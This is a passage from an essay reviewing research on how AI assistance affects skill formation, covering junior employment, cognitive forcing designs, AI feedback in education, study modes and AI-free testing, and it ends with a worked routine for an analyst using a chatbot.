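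In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) shows that expertise could suffer even if no junior job disappears. In Ide's model, juniors end up as skilled as the expert they worked for. Suppose the best analyst in a city needs four juniors for a project, and AI reduces this to two. A weaker analyst, who couldn't find affordable staff before, hires the other two. More work gets done and everyone has a job, but the next generation will have only two people as good as the best analyst, instead of four. The two juniors who left would have paid the best analyst to keep them, but they have no savings and can't borrow against expertise they don't yet have.

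AI can also have the opposite effect. If it reduces the best analyst's supervision work enough for her to run three projects at once, she will need six juniors, and more people will learn from her than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better. In a related model, Afrouzi and colleagues (2026) examine how automation and the creation of new tasks affect what workers learn on the job and their progress to manager.

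These models explain how the damage could happen, but they aren't evidence that it is happening. Ide's basic model assumes that every routine task gives juniors the same access to the expert's knowledge, although Ide later relaxes this. A junior who spends her evenings formatting tables may learn very little from it, and she would lose little if AI took over the tables and the expert still talked to her. People also find ways to pay for training, such as university fees, but fees work less well for tacit knowledge, because a university can't easily teach what experts can't put into words.

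### Fewer junior jobs

Employment records fit the worry so far. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied data from ADP, a large American payroll company. Since late 2022, they found, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had fared much better. Also that year, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment had fallen at American firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that hadn't, mostly because the adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissed more.

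AI isn't the only possible cause of the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A company that needs to save money can stop hiring beginners more easily than it can dismiss experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors still found the decline when they allowed for shocks to whole firms and when they left out technology companies. That makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a firm short of money may cut some junior jobs before others. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Their main result covers workers of all ages, though, so it could miss a loss confined to beginners. All these results predate the current coding agents.

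Even if AI did cause the decline in junior jobs, the decline doesn't show that there are fewer experts yet. A firm might need ten years to notice that it has nobody to promote. Employment figures could also look healthy if firms kept hiring juniors but had them paste questions into a chatbot, though those juniors might learn little. To test Ide's model, researchers would need to know which experts the juniors work with, and Ide notes that nobody has yet tracked where the affected workers went. There are only anecdotes of graduates joining smaller firms that used to have trouble attracting them.

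By the time the shortage appeared, AI might be doing the experts' work too. The rival insurer might then never need to replace its retired analysts. It would depend on AI even more, but this would harm it only if the AI failed, became too expensive or made mistakes that nobody there could recognise.

### The stock–formation gap

Fan argues that the available data can't show whether any of this is happening across the population. Fan uses the term "stock–formation gap" to mean that current data capture people using the abilities they already have (the "stock") well, but capture people acquiring new ones ("formation") poorly. The same person can be doing both at once, as when an experienced Python programmer learns Trio.

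AI companies' records cover millions of conversations, but they come disproportionately from skilled work. Fan compared 670 American occupations using Anthropic's data and found that average exposure to AI was 12% to 13% in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those that require little preparation. The records also don't show what users can do without AI, so an analyst who would only be annoyed by a chatbot outage could look the same in them as one who has forgotten how to read a trial.

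Experiments do test this, but on far fewer people, and none has followed them through years of ordinary chatbot use. The ALEKS and Codeforces records come closer to that, but they don't show who used AI.

Fan also looked for evidence in a public set of AI conversations from 181 university students, together with their grades. The students did much better on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they couldn't. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so Fan couldn't attribute the difference to AI. There were too few students to tell whether those who used AI in different ways learned different amounts. Fan therefore concludes that the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI is eroding the ability to learn across the whole population or leaving it intact.

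## Which ways of using AI keep the thinking with the person?

The simplest way for a person to keep doing her own thinking is to answer a question before seeing the AI's answer. The trainee in the emergency department missed this step because the software wrote its assessment before she had made up her mind. If she had first written "pneumonia" and then read "blood clot", she would have had a conflict to explain, and people usually think harder when they notice a conflict.

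### Answering before the machine does

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people stop and think before they accept an answer. The term comes from medicine, where checklists and planned pauses prompt doctors to consider another diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them, but it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

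Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing designs more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, though these people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all meals, the designs made almost no difference to accuracy. By a rough calculation, people who used them must have done about five points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. With a more accurate AI, that loss could outweigh the benefit. Forcing might still be worthwhile if it protected people's ability to do the task themselves, but the experiment didn't test them later without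 AI.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped most against wrong suggestions, but the average dislike was mild. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who enjoy it less at choosing both ingredients correctly, but the two groups benefited similarly at finding the carbohydrates.

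Tests with language models have given mixed results. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles, including the bat and the ball. People without help got 33% right, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who had a chance to answer alone first got 67%. The last group got only 38% right unaided and pulled ahead once they could use ChatGPT, probably because they asked it about twice as many questions as the group that had it from the start. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment shows that a first attempt can make people use good advice more, but not that they would reject bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients might become violent.

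Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied a task closer to the insurance analyst's in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They gave 393 people documents that took different sides and varied in trustworthiness, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

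When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. When they had 30 minutes, those who started alone wrote better essays and remembered the documents better. The people who did well with 30 minutes included those who never got a chatbot, so the time they spent alone with the documents probably explains their results. People's ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between the groups, which suggests that they wouldn't have noticed what they lost by starting with the chatbot.

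The best evidence for answering first comes from a field experiment with a delayed test without AI. In *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, Ates (2026) randomly assigned 48 course sections at four universities, with 1,176 first-year science students, to four kinds of feedback. Students wrote three short scientific arguments over several weeks and revised each one. The AI, based on GPT-5, criticised their drafts but didn't rewrite them. For the delayed test, in the last week of the ten-week study, students wrote a new argument under supervision, scored from 4 to 16.

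| Feedback on drafts | Average improvement between drafts | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates only | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI only | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Own assessment, then AI | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Own assessment, then classmates, then AI | 4.31 | 12.88 |

AI feedback alone improved the drafts more than classmates' feedback did, but it did not improve what students could later do by themselves. Students who had to judge their own draft before seeing the AI's criticism did better on the later task than those who went straight to the AI (d = 0.39).

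They also did more work, as Ates acknowledges, so the order of the steps may matter less than the extra effort. And no group assessed its own drafts without then getting AI feedback, so it isn't clear that the AI contributed anything to the later gain. The result is still useful to a teacher deciding how to use a feedback tool, because a short self-assessment is easy to add and seems to help students become better writers rather than only produce better drafts.

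### Corrections, questions and coaching

Another remedy is to change what the AI gives people. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish maths experiment avoided the harm that the plain chatbot caused, but it didn't teach students more than a textbook. A tutor that only asks questions might work better still, since it leaves even more of the thinking to the student.

*Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback that asked questions with feedback that gave direct advice over a semester. The 329 students, on a university design and programming course, wrote study materials such as multiple-choice questions for their classmates. If a question's wrong answers were too easy to spot, direct feedback would suggest a more tempting one, while reflective feedback would ask whether all the answers seemed to belong to the same category. A third group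 got a mixture of both.

Students revised 12.1% of their drafts after reflective feedback, 21.1% after direct feedback and 27.5% after a mixture of the two. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Making people work harder doesn't help if they don't know where to start, and a beginner who can't see what is wrong with her question may not know how to use a hint.

But revising is a poor measure of learning. A student who thought hard about a reflective question and left her draft alone might have learned more than one who pasted in a suggestion. The finished materials were also about equally good in all three groups. Fan treats the experiment as evidence that the kind of help changes people's own ability, but Alsaiari and colleagues never tested students without AI.

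*Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) shows that students' use of AI feedback depends heavily on how a course presents it. When students had to ask for feedback, they did so for only 1% of their drafts. When they were given feedback and could select the suggestions they wanted, they selected some for 63% of drafts, and this version led to the most revision.

An AI can also coach a person who does the whole task themselves. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people hold three short text conversations with an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a man who has just lost his job. Many people respond to such news with unsolicited advice. Between conversations, some participants got an AI coach's comments on their messages, some watched two videos of less than a minute each, some got both, and the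 rest only practised.

Compared with practice alone, the coach raised people's overall score by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55 and the combination by 1.26. The overall score adds together six behaviours, such as encouraging the other person to say more. On any single behaviour, the coach's effect was between about 0.2 and 0.6. The coach was absent during the conversations, so people were using what they had learned. Doing the work oneself may be necessary for learning such a skill, but it was rarely enough here. Among people who practised without feedback, 2.9% clearly improved, compared with 21.6% of those with the coach.

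All this happened in one session, and a language model did the scoring. Human judges mostly agreed with it about which conversations were better, but they may find the improvement less striking than 0.98 suggests. Kumar and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the time, an observer would prefer a typical person's conversation after coaching. Based on the curve they fitted to the judges' choices, the figure is closer to 58%.

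Questions can also be about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging its draft. Questions about what the plan assumed reduced over-reliance the most and didn't make the task feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, and combining both kinds of question may have been counterproductive. Yet users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the designs by asking its customers would probably have picked the less effective one.

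### Making a synthesis easier to check

A synthesis could also show its sources and where they disagree, so that readers can see the conflict. But links or citations alone aren't enough. Melumad and Yun's participants mostly ignored the links beside a synthesis, and doctors accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with a citation.

According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of five studies with 731 participants by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Five links under a paragraph about knee injections don't meet this condition, because the analyst would have to read five papers. A table with a row for each trial might meet it. The columns could give the number of patients, the kind of injury, the comparison group and the result, each with the supporting sentence from the paper.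 She could check an entry in under a minute, and two blank spaces under "comparison group" would be hard to miss. It is not known whether she would learn as much from noticing the blanks as from finding the flaw in the papers.

People do follow references in some settings. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, 2025) describes practice exams for a large biology course. Students had to explain each answer and rate their confidence, and the AI's feedback pointed them to the relevant part of the textbook. About 40% used these references. They had an exam coming up and had just found out what they didn't know, which gave them more reason to open the textbook than a link at the bottom of a finished answer would.

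Alternatively, an expert can check AI-written material before anyone studies it. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) evaluated this in a first-year economics course at a British university. For the second half of the course, a lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user uploads, to produce podcasts, lists of common questions and quizzes. A teaching assistant the students knew corrected these materials and put her name to them. The course had no such materials in its first half, or in either half the previous year.

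Marks in the second half of the course, which had the new materials, were 2.34 points out of 50 higher than the first half's results would predict. The bottom fifth of students accounted for about three quarters of the gain. The share of marks below 60%, an important boundary for British degrees, fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in the second half and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in the first. The combined difference is 24.7 percentage points, but nearly half of it comes from marks getting worse in the first half. Students may simply have moved their revision time to the half with podcasts.

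The average gain also depends on a few very low marks from the year before, although the result at the 60% boundary holds without them. Most importantly, no students received the same materials unchecked, so the extra quizzes might have helped weak students just as much without the teaching assistant's corrections. Generating and checking the materials took only about half an hour a week. One student said the checking made him "more critical, not less", because he could stop looking for mistakes and ask deeper questions.

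Having an expert check the material suits people who need to learn its content. A first-year student trying to understand inflation gains little from hunting for errors in a podcast. But the analyst needs to be able to judge whether a summary is right, and a colleague who did all the checking for her would take away that practice too.

### Study modes

AI companies have built some of these ideas into their products. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, with questions about what the student already knows, hints, and checks of her understanding before moving on. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude that responds to a problem with guiding questions. The version for programmers can leave short pieces of code for the user to write. Google's Guided Learning, in Gemini, teaches a topic step by step with diagrams and quizzes.

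A student can easily leave any of these modes by switching it off or asking the same question in an ordinary chat. When OpenAI launched its version, it gave parents and schools no way to lock it on. Being able to leave easily is reasonable for an adult who sometimes just needs an answer. But the students the mode was meant to help, such as a tired one with an essay due at midnight, are the most likely to switch it off.

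There is little independent evidence on these study modes. The maths students in Sierra Leone learned more with Gemini, but that experiment was not independent of Google and did not test the chatbot alone. Comparing students who turn a study mode on with those who don't would be misleading, because keen students are more likely to turn it on. A good trial would randomly assign students to the study mode or the ordinary chatbot, let them leave either as they normally could, and test them later without AI.

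It should also include a third group that has to attempt each problem and then sees the full answer. Cao and colleagues found that students learned more from immediate corrections than from hints that led them to the correction, so a study mode that withholds the answer for too long may do worse than a much simpler design.

### Tests and practice without AI

Schools and employers can require people to show what they can do alone, a requirement that an individual often can't impose. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) proposes a scale for such evidence. A person's own claim to understand something ranks low, explaining the main reasoning under questioning ranks higher, and handling a suitable new task ranks highest. Nobody has yet calibrated the scale, but it fits what philosophers such as Hills say about understanding.

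An oral examination can test both of the higher levels in a few minutes. The examiner asks the analyst why she gave two of the knee studies less weight, then asks her to assess a sixth. If she has memorised an AI's explanation, her answer about the new study will probably show it. The main drawback is the staff time required. Examining 300 students for 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, before any marking. Nervous students and those working in a second language may also do worse than they should, and some examiners may ask harder questions than others.

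A supervised written test is cheaper and more consistent across students, and taking one can also help them learn. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who read a passage and then tried to recall it remembered 56% of it a week later, while those who read it twice remembered 42%. Frequent short tests without AI might therefore be worth setting even if nobody records the marks.

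Graduates may need to notice when AI is wrong, and a test that allows AI can't show whether they could. This is a reason to also test students without AI, even though some people object that graduates will never have to work without it. A course can set one test with AI and one without, and see which students do well only on the first.

At work, the equivalent is regular practice by hand, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allowed. An insurer could ask each analyst to write one memo in ten without AI, which would give up a tenth of the time that AI saves. These memos could cover old cases whose answers are already known, so that an analyst's mistake harms no patient. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, because nobody has run a long trial with office workers.

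The two largest US school districts have gone further. In September 2026, according to Education Week, New York City banned generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages. The case for such rules is strongest for young children, who have no earlier skill to fall back on. Calculators did little harm partly because pupils learned arithmetic first. A ban also spares teachers from deciding which uses of a chatbot count as cheating.

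But a ban at school does little about homework, where much of the copying presumably happens. New York's ban also covers the ages at which the problem seems smallest. In the ALEKS maths records, study time fell much less in middle school than in high school. New York's officials could reply that they want to prevent a habit before it forms. But both districts also give up supervised uses that seem to help, like the lessons in Sierra Leone. Students whose parents can teach them to use AI well will lose less than those who would have learned it at school.

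### The analyst's five studies again

Suppose the analyst has an afternoon for her memo on knee injections. She can hand over the search by asking a chatbot for links to trials of the injection, without summaries. It finds the five studies in a minute, and she gives up no practice she needs, as long as she also searches a medical database for any it missed.

Next she reads the methods and results of each study and fills in her own table of patients, injuries and comparison groups. Before asking the chatbot for its opinion, she writes that the injection probably doesn't work and gives her main reason. She adds that she is about 70% sure and that the third favourable study bothers her. Writing down her own conclusion first is the step with the best support, from Ates's experiment and from the people who had 30 minutes with their documents. The same research suggests that she would do better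 to start with the chatbot if her manager wanted an answer in ten minutes.

Now she shows the chatbot her conclusion and the papers, and asks what is wrong with her reasoning. She asks for direct criticism because a vague invitation to reflect might leave her conclusion unchanged. She also asks what her conclusion assumes, and the chatbot replies that she has assumed all the patients had the same condition. She rereads the papers and finds that their conditions differed, so she narrows her conclusion to long-standing arthritis and writes down which criticism changed her mind.

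The chatbot can then draft the memo from her notes. She compares each claim in the draft with her table, which takes a few minutes because she made the table herself. She also needs a check that could reveal a mistake she and the chatbot share. Asking a second chatbot is a weak test because, as Shintani warns, several AI models may rely on the same unsupported source. Instead, she looks for a recent review by independent experts, or asks a colleague who knows about trials to read the memo before the insurer refuses any claims.

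No experiment has tested this whole routine on people like her. It takes perhaps three hours, compared with five minutes for the paragraph, so she might reserve it for decisions that affect many patients and for the kinds of evidence she expects to see again.

A week later, when her manager sends the sixth study, she closes the chatbot and writes her answer first. If she can't say why the missing comparison group matters, she goes back to the two studies with the same flaw before asking the chatbot anything.
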